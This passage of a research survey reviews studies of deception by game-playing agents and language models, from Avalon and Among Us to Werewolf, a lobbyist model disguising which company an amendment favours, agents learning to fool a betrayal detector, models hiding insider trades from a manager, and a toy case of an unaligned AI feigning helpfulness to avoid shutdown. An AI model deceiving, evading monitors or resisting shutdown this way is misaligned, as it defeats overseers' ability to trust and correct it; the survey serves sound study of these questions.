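Pittaras then trained a second network to recognise betrayals from 33 features of the agents' behaviour, such as their hunger, rewards and past messages. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 68 percent, compared with 49 percent for a baseline that guessed from probabilities. When he used the network's output as a penalty during training, the agents' betrayal scores fell almost to zero, apparently because the agents learned to fool a detector that had worked when they had no reason to evade it.

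### DeepRole and the spies of Avalon

The players in all these games know who is on whose side, but in Avalon, which Sane and colleagues also used, two of the five players are secretly spies. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who they are. Players take turns proposing a team for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal. If it passes, each team member secretly supports or sabotages the mission, and the players learn only how many sabotaged it. The spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, one of the spies guesses who Merlin is, and the loyal side wins only if the guess is wrong.

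Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built an agent for this game called DeepRole. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to assign the roles, and updates them as follows:

new belief in ρ ∝ prior belief in ρ × (0 if ρ is impossible, otherwise 1) × probability of everyone's play if ρ is true

Here ρ is one assignment of roles. The last factor is Bayes' rule, as in Vera's suspicion of Cora. The middle factor is a logical deduction. Suppose that players 1 and 2 go on a mission and it fails. At least one of them must be a spy, which eliminates the 18 of the 60 assignments in which both are loyal. Bayes' rule alone would miss this, because DeepRole calculates each player's probabilities separately. If both were loyal, each would certainly have supported the mission, so their play looks normal unless the mission's failure is taken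 into account.

DeepRole chooses its actions by counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the poker programs. It cannot search to the end of a game with at least 10⁵⁶ information sets, so it looks ahead to a later proposal and uses a neural network to estimate the outcome from there. Each of its 45 networks covers a different stage of the game, taking the current beliefs and returning the loyal side's chance of winning under every assignment of roles. Serrino and colleagues trained the networks from the last stage to the first, using each stage's network to solve the one before.

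The proof that this method approaches an equilibrium covers only two players, so Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole in play, including 2,189 online games that mixed people and agents. A person who joined four DeepRole agents won 38.8 percent of the time, while a fifth DeepRole agent in the same seat won 46.9 percent. With four people, DeepRole won 60.0 percent of the time and a fifth person won 48.1 percent, even though DeepRole had never seen a human game and could not read or write in the chat that the people used. This last comparison includes only 80 games with DeepRole, and when they were split by team, DeepRole's lead on each side was only slightly larger than its standard error.

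DeepRole also learned some concealment. In one game, an agent playing as Merlin exasperated a human teammate by voting against missions that it knew contained no spies. This makes sense as a way to look ignorant, since a Merlin who always votes correctly is easy to identify. The votes misled the teammate too, which was unavoidable because the spies see anything Merlin communicates to a teammate. Serrino and colleagues took the example from a player's video commentary and did not count how often such votes happened.

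### What co-training produced in Hidden Agenda

DeepRole plans with an explicit list of roles. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) gave actor-critic agents only a partial view of a map. Four Crewmates carry fuel to a ship while one Impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. If a Crewmate outside the beam's range sees it fire, or if 200 steps pass, the players move to a room and vote on whom to remove. For 25 steps they can see one another's votes and change their own, but they can't talk.

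With a standard actor-critic method, the Impostor came to dominate in all 10 training runs, mostly by freezing the crew. Kopparapu and colleagues then made the agents predict everyone's role as an extra training task, and let the critic, but not the actor, see the true roles. With these changes, the Impostor dominated in five runs. The crew won in the other five, mainly by voting in three and by delivering fuel in two. In those runs, Crewmates had learned to recognise the Impostor before it learned to play its own role well.

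The agents learned several tactics that were not specifically rewarded. Crewmates kept their distance from other players, and in some runs they worked in pairs and voted with their partners. Some Impostors attacked only isolated Crewmates to avoid witnesses. In one game, the Impostor shot at a Crewmate and missed. The other players apparently could not tell which of the two had fired, and voted out the Crewmate. They voted out the Impostor in the next round of voting, after it had missed again.

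That innocent player's removal suggests that other players held a false belief, but the Impostor may have just been lucky. The agents also trained with the same four partners in fixed roles, so their tactics may depend on habits that new partners would not share.

### Optimal play with secret teams

Neither experiment had a perfect strategy to compare its agents with. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, provided one by defining equilibrium for these games. They split each player into a loyal version and a spy version, and chance decides which of them acts. The others see only the name that the two versions share. This turns the game into a contest between two fixed teams, and its value to the loyal team is

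max over loyal strategies x of [min over spy strategies y of u(x, y)]

where u is the loyal team's expected payoff. The loyal team commits to its best joint plan, and the spies know the plan and respond as well as they can. A Nash equilibrium would be too weak a standard, because a team could satisfy it while stuck with a poor plan that two members would have to change together.

The definition requires the loyal team to commit to its strategy first. If the spies committed first, the loyal players could plan to open the game by announcing a long password, and anyone who didn't know it would be a spy. Because the loyal team commits first, the spies know any such password and can imitate loyal players in everything they say. Committing first is therefore a disadvantage here, unlike for a Stackelberg leader.

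Small details can still expose a spy who imitates loyal players. Suppose that two loyal players and one spy draw role cards and then elect a winner. The spy claims to be loyal, so the loyal team can win at most two times in three. If one loyal card is marked with a star and the other with a circle, and everyone announces their mark, the spy has to claim one that a loyal player also claims. The players then elect whoever made the unique claim, so the loyal team always wins.

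Carminati and colleagues also calculated exact values for five-player Avalon. The loyal side wins 30 percent of games without special roles and two-thirds of games with Merlin. A blind guess among the three loyal players would also miss Merlin two-thirds of the time, so against perfect play the spies can do no better than guess. If Merlin cannot see one of the two spies, the loyal side wins 41 percent of games.

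DeepRole played the version with Merlin. The loyal side won only 34.4 percent of games among five DeepRole agents and 40.3 percent of games among five people. Much of this gap may come from communication. The exact solution lets players send private messages and use a cryptographic procedure that replaces a trusted mediator, who would collect everyone's reports and recommend moves. The DeepRole agents sent no messages, and the people had only a public chat that the spies could read.

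## Language models trained by reinforcement in social games

DeepRole could vote and propose teams in Avalon, but it could not argue its case as a language model can. A language model is a network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes sentences by predicting one token after another. In a game, it receives the rules, its secret role and the discussion so far as one long text. Each token it writes is an action, so a false alibi is a series of a dozen or so actions.

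Such a policy does not start from random play. The text it learned from contains alibis, con tricks and accounts of poker games, so it may mislead other players before it has earned any reward. Rewards are also hard to assign, because a game may run to thousands of tokens and end in a single win or loss. A common solution is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which plays the same starting position several times and compares the results. Suppose a model plays eight times and wins three, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantages are:

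win: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29
loss: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

Training then makes everything the model wrote in the three wins more likely and everything it wrote in the five losses less likely, so a lie in a winning game gets the same credit as a true remark in the same game.

Some of the experiments below change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Others change only its prompt, the text it receives, so any deception comes from what the model had already learned.

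### MACHIAVELLI

In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios. In each scenario the agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list. The benchmark labels these actions for 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, manipulation and killing, as well as for gains in power and harm to other characters' well-being (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*). The reference labels combine the judgements of several experts. An agent's deception score is the number of deceptive actions it takes in a game.

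Mujtaba and colleagues compared agents on ten of the games. The main one learned by Q-learning, with one network reading the scenario and another reading each possible action. The harm figures below are relative to an agent that picks at random, which scores 100:

| Agent | Game points | Deception | Manipulation | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 142 | 167 | 162 |
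| Trained for points with a harm penalty | 27.7 | 98 | 105 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered | 15.6 | 79 | 84 | 100 |
| Prompted language model | 12.8 | 107 | 100 | 104 |
| Prompted language model, told to be ethical | 12.4 | 108 | 99 | 97 |

Training for points made the agent more deceptive, but much of that deception earned it few points. Pan and colleagues devised a harm penalty that lowers an action's estimated value during training if a classifier predicts that the action is harmful. The penalty cut deception by almost a third and points by only 7 percent. The harm figures are totals, so an agent that keeps a story going longer has more chances to add to them.

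Mujtaba and colleagues' own method steers an agent after training, by mixing its policy with the preferences of an ethics classifier:

new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

If the agent would lie with probability 0.7 and the classifier gives lying 0.1, then α = 0.5 lowers the agent's probability of lying to 0.4. The table uses α = 0.5. Each agent was steered away from one kind of harm, and the points are an average over these agents. Steering avoids retraining, but it lowered the points by about half, and the same formula can make an agent more harmful.

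The language model in the table, LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, scored barely above random play, so its results are weak evidence about current models. The games also have only one player, so no other learner can come to distrust the agent. The agent chooses among actions that a game's author wrote.

### Rewards for listening and speaking

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) describes models trained to play a version of Among Us in which they write their own messages. Four crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject. The model, RWKV, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned without any records of people playing.

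The game's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with extra reward for completing tasks. Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. Between messages, the program asks each crewmate whom it would vote for. The listening signal is a loss, which training tries to reduce:

listening loss = −log(probability given to the real impostor)

A crewmate that gives the real impostor 25 percent has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives 80 percent has a loss of 0.22. The speaking reward is the change in the crewmates' beliefs after a message:

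speaking reward = total probability on the real impostor after the message − total before

Suppose three living crewmates put the probability that the impostor is guilty at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40 before a message, and at 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70 after it. The total rises from 0.90 to 1.80, so the speaker earns 0.90. Sarkar and colleagues reversed the sign for impostors, who earn reward by drawing suspicion away from themselves. This resembles the deception bonus of Aitchison and colleagues, except that Sarkar and colleagues query the listeners for their beliefs instead of estimating them.

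Crewmates trained on the game's reward alone voted almost at random, even when they had started with a model that could identify impostors. The full method doubled their win rate. Most of the gain came from the listening loss rather than the speaking reward. Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors and crewmates against each other's earlier versions, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 percent.

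The trained impostors accused other players and copied the way crewmates talked. Crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. But untrained impostors did the same to a lesser extent when they faced strong crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the model was imitating earlier messages in the discussion, which it could already do before any game training.

Crewmates also lied, sometimes inventing evidence to get the real impostor ejected, because the speaking reward depends on whether the listeners reach the right conclusion, regardless of whether the evidence is true. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped talking and voted out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that the others could not rely on a private convention.

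### One model in every seat

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used self-play in Werewolf. The werewolves know one another, while the villagers must identify them and vote them out. Some villagers have special powers. The Seer, for example, can learn other players' roles.

Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate human experts' games and then played every role itself. At the end of a game, each player on the winning side received a reward of 1 and each loser received 0. Players eliminated early got only 75 percent of their reward, so a winning werewolf received more if it had not been caught. The actor-critic method divided the credit first among a player's turns, then among the tokens in each turn.

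One side always wins, so even a badly played game produces positive rewards. Jiang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 check each message and withheld credit for a turn if its message was unnatural or garbled. Training failed without such safeguards.

The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent with the trained model. Jiang and colleagues also found that surviving werewolves hid their identity in 59 percent of interactions, for instance by claiming to be the Seer, compared with 35 percent for werewolves who were eliminated. Surviving werewolves also manipulated votes more often (43 percent, compared with 26 percent).

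These percentages compare players with different outcomes, not the model before and after training, so they don't show that training made the werewolves more deceptive. Concealment may have helped werewolves survive, or players already under suspicion may have had fewer chances to conceal their role. The model had also learned from human games in which werewolves lie, so it may have copied the false Seer claim from those games.

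### Is winning enough of a signal?

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* that their models often learned little when rewarded only for winning. They trained one player at a time against fixed, untrained language models in six games, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended around 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the whole run.

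When each Avalon role was trained separately, only the Assassin, the spy who guesses Merlin's identity at the end, improved steadily. A large part of the Assassin's reward depends on that guess, and the model learned to say very little before making it. The Minion, an ordinary spy, has to stay hidden through many votes and discussions, and a single win or loss gave it little information about how to do so.

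Zhang and colleagues therefore rewarded influence directly. In One Night Werewolf, a short version of the game with a single final vote, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf does. The trained Minion picks another player to blame. Its reward depends on how many of the others vote for that player and not for the werewolf. The table shows the change from the first 20 training steps to the last 20:

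| Model | Votes for the player blamed | Votes kept off the werewolf | Werewolf side's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7% | +36.5% | +48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8% | +12.2% | +16.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8% | +3.4% | +5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2% | +3.4% | +6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1% | +3.3% | +4.1% |

This is the clearest case here of reward teaching a language model to mislead, since the Minion knows that the player it blames is not the werewolf. The effect varied widely, even between four training runs of the same model, where it ranged from 7.0 to 26.3 percent. The reward is also based on votes rather than beliefs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a message might influence votes through evidence, repetition, confidence or a quirk of the model that reads it.

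Their strongest results came from training the honest side in nine-player Werewolf. They rewarded all the good players for identifying werewolves and for getting others to follow their votes. The good side's win rate rose from about 10 percent to at least 95 percent. It won between 72 and 96 percent of games against nine different models playing the werewolves.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, had more success than Zhang and colleagues with a reward for winning. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning play by stronger models in three hidden-role games. They then trained it with GRPO, having it play each starting position eight times. It controlled one seat, with fixed copies of the imitation-trained model as teammates, against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. Its win rate on these games rose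 from 33 percent to 57 percent after imitation and 81 percent after reinforcement learning. The imitation stage may explain why they had more success.

He and colleagues also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never met. These are its win rates over the three training games and three new ones, split by side:

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement |
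|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden players, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding the hidden players, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Staying hidden, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement made the model much better at hiding from Gemma, but no better at hiding from the new opponent, Qwen3.8. The model had probably learned Gemma's weaknesses as a detective, much as AlphaExploitem learned the habits of flawed poker players. Qwen3.8 may instead be harder to fool, although the model's gains in finding hidden players did extend to games against it. The hiding ability that the model retained against Qwen3.8 came from imitating other models.

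The training also had little effect on other kinds of game. When He and colleagues ranked the model in 17 social games, its overall rating rose, but its results in the bluffing games did not change significantly.

### A lobbyist that improves without training

In *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024) made a language model's deception harder to detect without changing the model's weights. One model plays a lobbyist and drafts an amendment to a real US congressional bill. The amendment has a stated public purpose but must also benefit a particular company without revealing which one. A second model, the critic, sees the amendment and a list of companies, and ranks the companies by how much they would benefit.

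If the critic ranks the right company first, it explains how it could tell. The lobbyist then plans a better disguise and tries again, up to two more times. In one example, the lobbyist replaces research funding for "cardiovascular diseases" with funding for "regenerative medicines". The change still benefits a company that uses stem cells to treat heart disease, but makes the company harder to identify.

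The critics identified between 43 and 84 percent of the companies from the first drafts. Random guessing would identify about 21 percent, given the number of companies listed for each bill. After the rewrites, the identification rate fell by amounts ranging from 13.8 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model to 42.4 for the largest. The largest model's amendments still delivered 83.5 percent of the intended benefits, compared with 96.1 percent in the first drafts.

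Repeated attempts alone could explain some of this fall. The exchange ends the first time the critic is wrong, so only the drafts it caught are rewritten. If its rankings vary at all, some rewrites will get past it even when they are no better than the originals.

The process that Dogra and colleagues call "verbal reinforcement" changes only the text in the lobbyist's prompt, so a new lobbyist without that text would start from the beginning. The researchers also instructed the lobbyist to hide the benefit, so it did not discover for itself that deception works. When they removed that instruction in a smaller test, the critic identified 78 percent of the companies instead of 62 percent.

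### How untrained models deceive

We need to know how models behave without reward to tell what reward adds. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* describes 1,100 text-based games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2, which received the rules and their roles but no training in the game. Another model, Gemini, labelled 91.2 percent of the misleading remarks as equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", and only 2.2 percent as falsehoods.

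Players equivocated more in games with more ejections, but no type of deception significantly predicted who won. The researchers suggest that safety training discourages models from stating outright falsehoods, which makes vagueness the safer option. But a vague remark is weak evidence of deceit, since a player with nothing to hide may also be vague.

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result in a version of Among Us built in Minecraft, where models that can process images move around, complete tasks and attack one another. Over 192 matches, specific false claims, such as invented alibis and counter-accusations, outnumbered equivocation by more than 60 to 1. If hedged remarks, which the paper classifies as concealment, are counted as equivocation, the ratio is still about 12 to 1.

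The two experiments used different models and definitions, and half of the impostor set-ups in the Minecraft game also included a prompt that explained deceptive tactics and gave worked examples. We cannot tell which of these differences matters most, but the balance between lies and vagueness doesn't seem to be a fixed property of untrained language models.

Ahn and colleagues also found that impostors' actions were more closely associated with winning than their words. The number of times impostors killed while avoiding witnesses correlated with winning at 0.43, compared with 0.16 for counter-accusations and about zero for invented alibis. This comparison favours actions because impostors win by reducing the number of crewmates, so every kill brings them closer to victory.

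Pretending to do tasks is better evidence that deception is useful, because it does not itself kill any players. In a second experiment with 12 models, the three most successful impostors pretended 12.6 times per game, while the three least successful did so 1.9 times. But models that won often as impostors also tended to win often as crewmates (correlation 0.71), so general skill at the game may explain much of the difference.

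*When Agents Lie* (2026) and *Evolving Deception* (2026) give further evidence that models can lie without training aimed at it. *When Agents Lie* had three current models play repeated games in groups of five, in which they could announce their moves. Before making an announcement, some models privately wrote that they planned to break it, although such plans may not reflect how a model reaches its choice. In *Evolving Deception*, models competed in bidding contests. Those designed to reason at length told more elaborate lies than the others but did not win more often.

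### What reward adds

Untrained models can already invent alibis, shift blame and fake tasks, so reward may mainly affect how often they deceive and how well the deception works. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that untrained models deceived in a role-playing task and an online shopping task. After reinforcement learning for task success, the same kinds of model deceived almost every time in all the tasks tested. Raters rarely saw everything the agents had done, so hidden shortcuts raised an agent's success without lowering its rating. The paper's alternative training method brought the rate of deception close to zero while keeping the models successful at their tasks.

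This is stronger evidence than a higher win rate because it measures deception directly. It does not establish that the models learned a new kind of deception, since training can make a model use an existing trick every time if the trick earns reward. Experiments on language models trained on ordinary human text cannot test whether reward produces bluffing from scratch, as the DeepNash experiments did.

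Training can also make inherited deception less common. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated job managing investments, along with an illegal tip about a merger. No prompt told them to use the tip or to hide that they had. In 31 percent of runs, single agents traded on the tip, concealed this in a report and kept up the deception when a manager questioned them. Teams of three did so in 62 percent. After Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty that did not involve trading, the teams' rate fell to 30 percent.

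## How deception is defined and measured in trained agents

Onyame and colleagues could tell when their investment models deceived because they had planted the illegal tip and could read the reports in which the models hid it. Researchers studying a Stratego agent have no such reports, so they have to judge from its moves and its opponent's reactions whether it misled the opponent and whether it did so on purpose.

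### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a philosophical definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They replace "belief" and "intention" with tests of behaviour in a structural causal game. This is a diagram of a game's chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what and what each player can see. Adding an arrow lets a player see a fact that was hidden, and a researcher can then work out how the player's choices would change. The definitions are:

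- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false.
- An agent intends to influence something if that influence was the reason for its decision. Had the effect already been achieved, it would have decided differently.
- An agent deceives a target about a statement if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the statement, the statement is false, and the agent does not believe it.

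The main example is a war game. A defender is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It retreats or defends, and an attacker then decides whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone. The defender gets 2 if the attacker holds off, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

In one equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender gets 2 by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating and being attacked. The attacker therefore never attacks, as if it knew the defender was strong. It would attack if it knew the defender was weak, so by this definition it believes the defender is strong, and this belief is wrong one time in ten. The weak defender intends to prevent the attack, because it would retreat and get 3 if the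 attacker would not attack either way. The defender does not believe that it is strong, since its choice does not depend on its strength. The weak defender has therefore deceived the attacker.

The definition excludes honest errors. If a submarine truthfully reports the position of a minefield and noise garbles the message, it does not intend the resulting false belief. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in also misleads the player, but believes the call is correct.

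The definition uses "believes" in an unusual sense. The attacker may know that one defender in ten is weak and hold off because the odds favour waiting, but the definition treats this sensible gamble as a belief that turns out false. Under this definition, a defender who always defends also does not believe it is strong, even when it can see that it is. Ward and colleagues accept that a yes-or-no notion of belief may be less precise than a continuous one, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

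An earlier definition, from *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), uses neither notion. Under this definition, an agent deceives a target if it has an incentive to influence the target that would vanish if the target could see the hidden fact, and if the target would then behave differently. In the paper's example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and a human can shut it down. An unaligned system loses 1 by helping people and gains 1 by refusing, but it also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. Openly refusing would lead to a shutdown and a total of 1 − 10 = −9, while helping keeps it running for a total of −1 + 10 = 9, so it helps. The definition also covers omissions and misleading side effects, so it sets a high standard for truthfulness but cannot separate deliberate deception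 from accidental misleading.

### Four conditions for a deceptive policy

Alon and colleagues require more of the victim. They call a policy deceptive only if it meets four conditions:

- **Incentive.** The policy earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy would.
- **False belief.** For some part of the game, the victim considers a wrong type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type.
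- **Regret.** The victim acts on this belief and does worse than it would have if it could see through the bluff.
- **Cognitive dominance.** The deceiver reasons at a deeper level than the victim, so the victim cannot work out what is happening.

The victim's false belief can be nested, meaning that it concerns what the deceiver believes. For example, a deceiver may convince the victim that the deceiver is friendly and also believes the victim is a friend.

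A victim cannot calculate its own regret, because that would require the insight it lacks. Alon and colleagues therefore use an estimate:

estimated regret = reward received − reward expected under the victim's belief

Deception can be estimated by subtracting the reward the victim expected from the reward it received. In the ultimatum game, a receiver who is sure that the sender is random expects 0.5 per round, so if it gets 0.1, the estimate is −0.4. In a zero-sum game, the victim's shortfall equals the deceiver's advantage. However, bad luck or a wrong model of an honest opponent can also make the estimate negative.

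Under the dominance condition, two players who reason equally deeply cannot deceive each other, however badly one misjudges the other. An agent also cannot deceive someone who knows it may be lying but guesses wrong about when. The condition excludes agents that do not model other minds, such as DeepNash, even though its bluffs seem to have misled people. Alon and colleagues conclude that deception requires theory of mind, but this follows from their definition.

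### What each measure misses

Few experiments test a whole definition. Most report one or two numbers, each of which captures a part of it.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Whether the agent succeeds | Whether it won by misleading anyone |
| Victim's probability on the truth | How well the victim knows a hidden fact | Who or what caused an error, and whether the victim acted on it |
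| Mutual information between private facts and actions | How much the actions reveal to someone who knows the policy | What someone with a wrong model of the policy concludes |
| Victim's regret | What the victim loses by its mistake | Deception that costs the victim nothing |
| Payoff over an honest benchmark | What misleading play adds to the agent's reward | Deception that fails or does not pay |
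| Labels on text | Whether a message looks false or misleading | Misleading actions, and the effect on the listener |

Mutual information, which Strouse and colleagues used to train Alice to hide her goal, can be high even when an observer is deceived. Suppose Alice always takes her first step towards the wrong goal. An observer who expects her to walk straight to her goal will guess wrong every time. But anyone who knows her habit can infer exactly where she is going from that step, so the mutual information is as high as it can be.

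The measured payoff of deception depends on what counts as honest. In the war game, a defender who retreats whenever it is weak averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. One who always defends averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, so bluffing gains 0.1 over retreating when weak. Ahmadi and colleagues instead compare the bluff with the best strategy the defender could announce. By that benchmark it gains nothing, because the attacker would still hold off if the defender announced that it would always defend.

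*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures of deception on conversations between language models, including one where a seller describes a house to a buyer. A judge model labelled each remark as deceptive or not, rated how deceptive it was from 1 to 5 and checked it for falsehoods. Another model estimated the listener's beliefs after each remark.

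Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it has one. A seller who talks vaguely about "plenty of room for the cars" might raise this to 90 percent, while an honest seller might lower it to 10 percent. Counting falsehoods could miss the vague remark, and measuring how far the buyer's belief moved would give both sellers the same score. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore proposed "belief misalignment", which measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth, and found that it matched human judgements of deception better than the other measures did. It still does not distinguish a dishonest seller from one who is mistaken about the house.

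Silence is also difficult to label. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minecraft game in which four language models choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room". Only one agent knows which room is which, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. Three judge models labelled the informed agent's messages, and a program combined these labels with the agent's moves to assign categories. On a sample of 24 runs, the categories agreed with those of three human annotators 85 percent of the time on average.

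Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others. The informed agent met this definition in 73 percent of 392 runs. Claude Opus 5 usually proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok 4.6 usually kept quiet or went along with a plan that put someone there. The classifier placed only one run in the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, so a researcher who counted only lies would probably have reported that these models were almost entirely honest.

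### Three cases, different verdicts

The definitions and measures can be compared on three examples from earlier sections. In Kuhn poker, the first player always bets with a King and bets a third of the time with a Jack. In this example, it holds the Jack and its opponent holds the Queen. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an extortioner announces its strategy, which has an extortion factor of 3, and the other player always cooperates. In the ultimatum game, a threshold sender first offers 0.4, as a random sender might, and then offers 0.1 in every later round.

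| Test | Bluff with the Jack | Open extortion | Posing as random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition | Deception if the opponent folds | Not deception | Deception |
| Alon and colleagues' four conditions | Not deception | Not deception | Deception |
| Score | −1/18 per hand over the whole game | 3.73 against 1.91 | 0.9 against 0.1 in later rounds |
| Victim's probability on the truth | Falls from 50% to 25% | 100% throughout | Falls from 33% to 9% after the first offer |
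| Mutual information | 0.46 bits out of a possible 1 | None, since nothing is private | Not measured |
| Victim's regret | None on average | None | About 0.4 per later round |
| Gain over the best announced strategy | None | None | Not measured |

The definitions differ only on the bluff, where the first player bets with the Jack. An opponent who folds the Queen acts as though it knew the bettor had the King, and would have called if it knew the bettor had the Jack, so it has a false belief under the 2023 definition. It is less clear whether the first player intends to cause that belief, because at equilibrium it does just as well by checking the Jack. However, betting the Jack does as well as checking only because the opponent sometimes folds.

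The bluff fails two of the four conditions because the opponent has no regret and the first player has no deeper insight to exploit. An opponent who reasoned more deeply would know how often the first player bluffs, but not the card, and would still expect to lose 1 whether it called or folded. The incentive condition is borderline. Bluffing earns the same as never bluffing, which satisfies Alon and colleagues' formula but not their verbal statement that deception must earn more than honesty.

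Averaging over bets can also hide the bluff. Three bets in four are honest and raise the opponent's probability on the true card from 50 to 75 percent, while the fourth is a bluff and lowers it to 25 percent. The average after a bet is 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 25 = 62.5 percent, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that betting leaves the opponent better informed.

The extortioner has the largest lead in average score of any strategy whose full results are known here, but it is not deceptive by any of the tests. The posing sender meets both definitions of deception, and the intention test works well on its opening offer. The sender gives away 0.4 only to make the receiver accept low offers later, and it would start low if the receiver were certain to accept anything.

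### Winning without lowering suspicion

A master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether win rates say anything about deception. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 8,718 games of Among Us with 21 language models. At each meeting, players stated how likely they thought every other player was to be an impostor, once before the discussion and once after it. An impostor's score is:

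deceptive efficacy = average of (each crewmate's suspicion before − suspicion after)

If three crewmates suspect an impostor at 20, 30 and 40 percent before a meeting and at 40, 30 and 50 percent after it, their average suspicion rises from 30 to 40 percent and the score is −0.10. A positive score would mean that, on average, they suspected the impostor less after the meeting.

All 21 models had negative average scores, from −0.005 to −0.167, when each played against copies of itself. Impostors nevertheless won about 26 percent of these games. They lied often because the program gave them a menu of cover stories, and in one test 54.6 percent of their remarks contained a deceptive alibi. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won by killing efficiently and surviving, not by changing what others believed.

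He then paired different models in 6,798 games and gave 20 of the models separate ratings as crewmates and impostors, based on how often they won. The crewmate ratings correlated at 0.81 with accuracy at identifying impostors. The impostor ratings correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.42) and at 0.47 with a measure that combines kills and survival. Two more sophisticated rating systems tracked deception no better.

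In his thesis, Mirakhor describes the relation between impostors' wins and deceptive efficacy in self-play as essentially flat, but his correlation table gives 0.65. In games between different models, the correlation ranges from 0.07 to 0.48, depending on the number of players and impostors. Win rates are therefore related to deception but are an unreliable guide to it.

A negative score also doesn't prove that an impostor deceived no one, because the test doesn't measure how suspicion would have changed without the deception. If a crewmate found the impostor near a body, the discussion might have raised suspicion from 25 to 70 percent had the impostor said nothing. An alibi that held it to 35 percent would have worked well but would still score −0.10. The test also misses anything an impostor gained earlier by pretending to do tasks, because it starts at the meeting.

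The stated beliefs may be less reliable than they look. Mirakhor reports that when different models played each other, their probabilities were within 2 percentage points of the true frequencies on average. In self-play, the average error was about 11 points. Impostors make up only about 2 to 6 percent of the players judged in the games between different models, compared with 20 to 37 percent in self-play, so a model that always called everyone innocent would look accurate in the games between different models.

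### Can a network intend to deceive?

None of these tests establishes whether a policy network has beliefs or intentions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that distinguishing strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They also argue that the evidence may not settle such claims for current language models.

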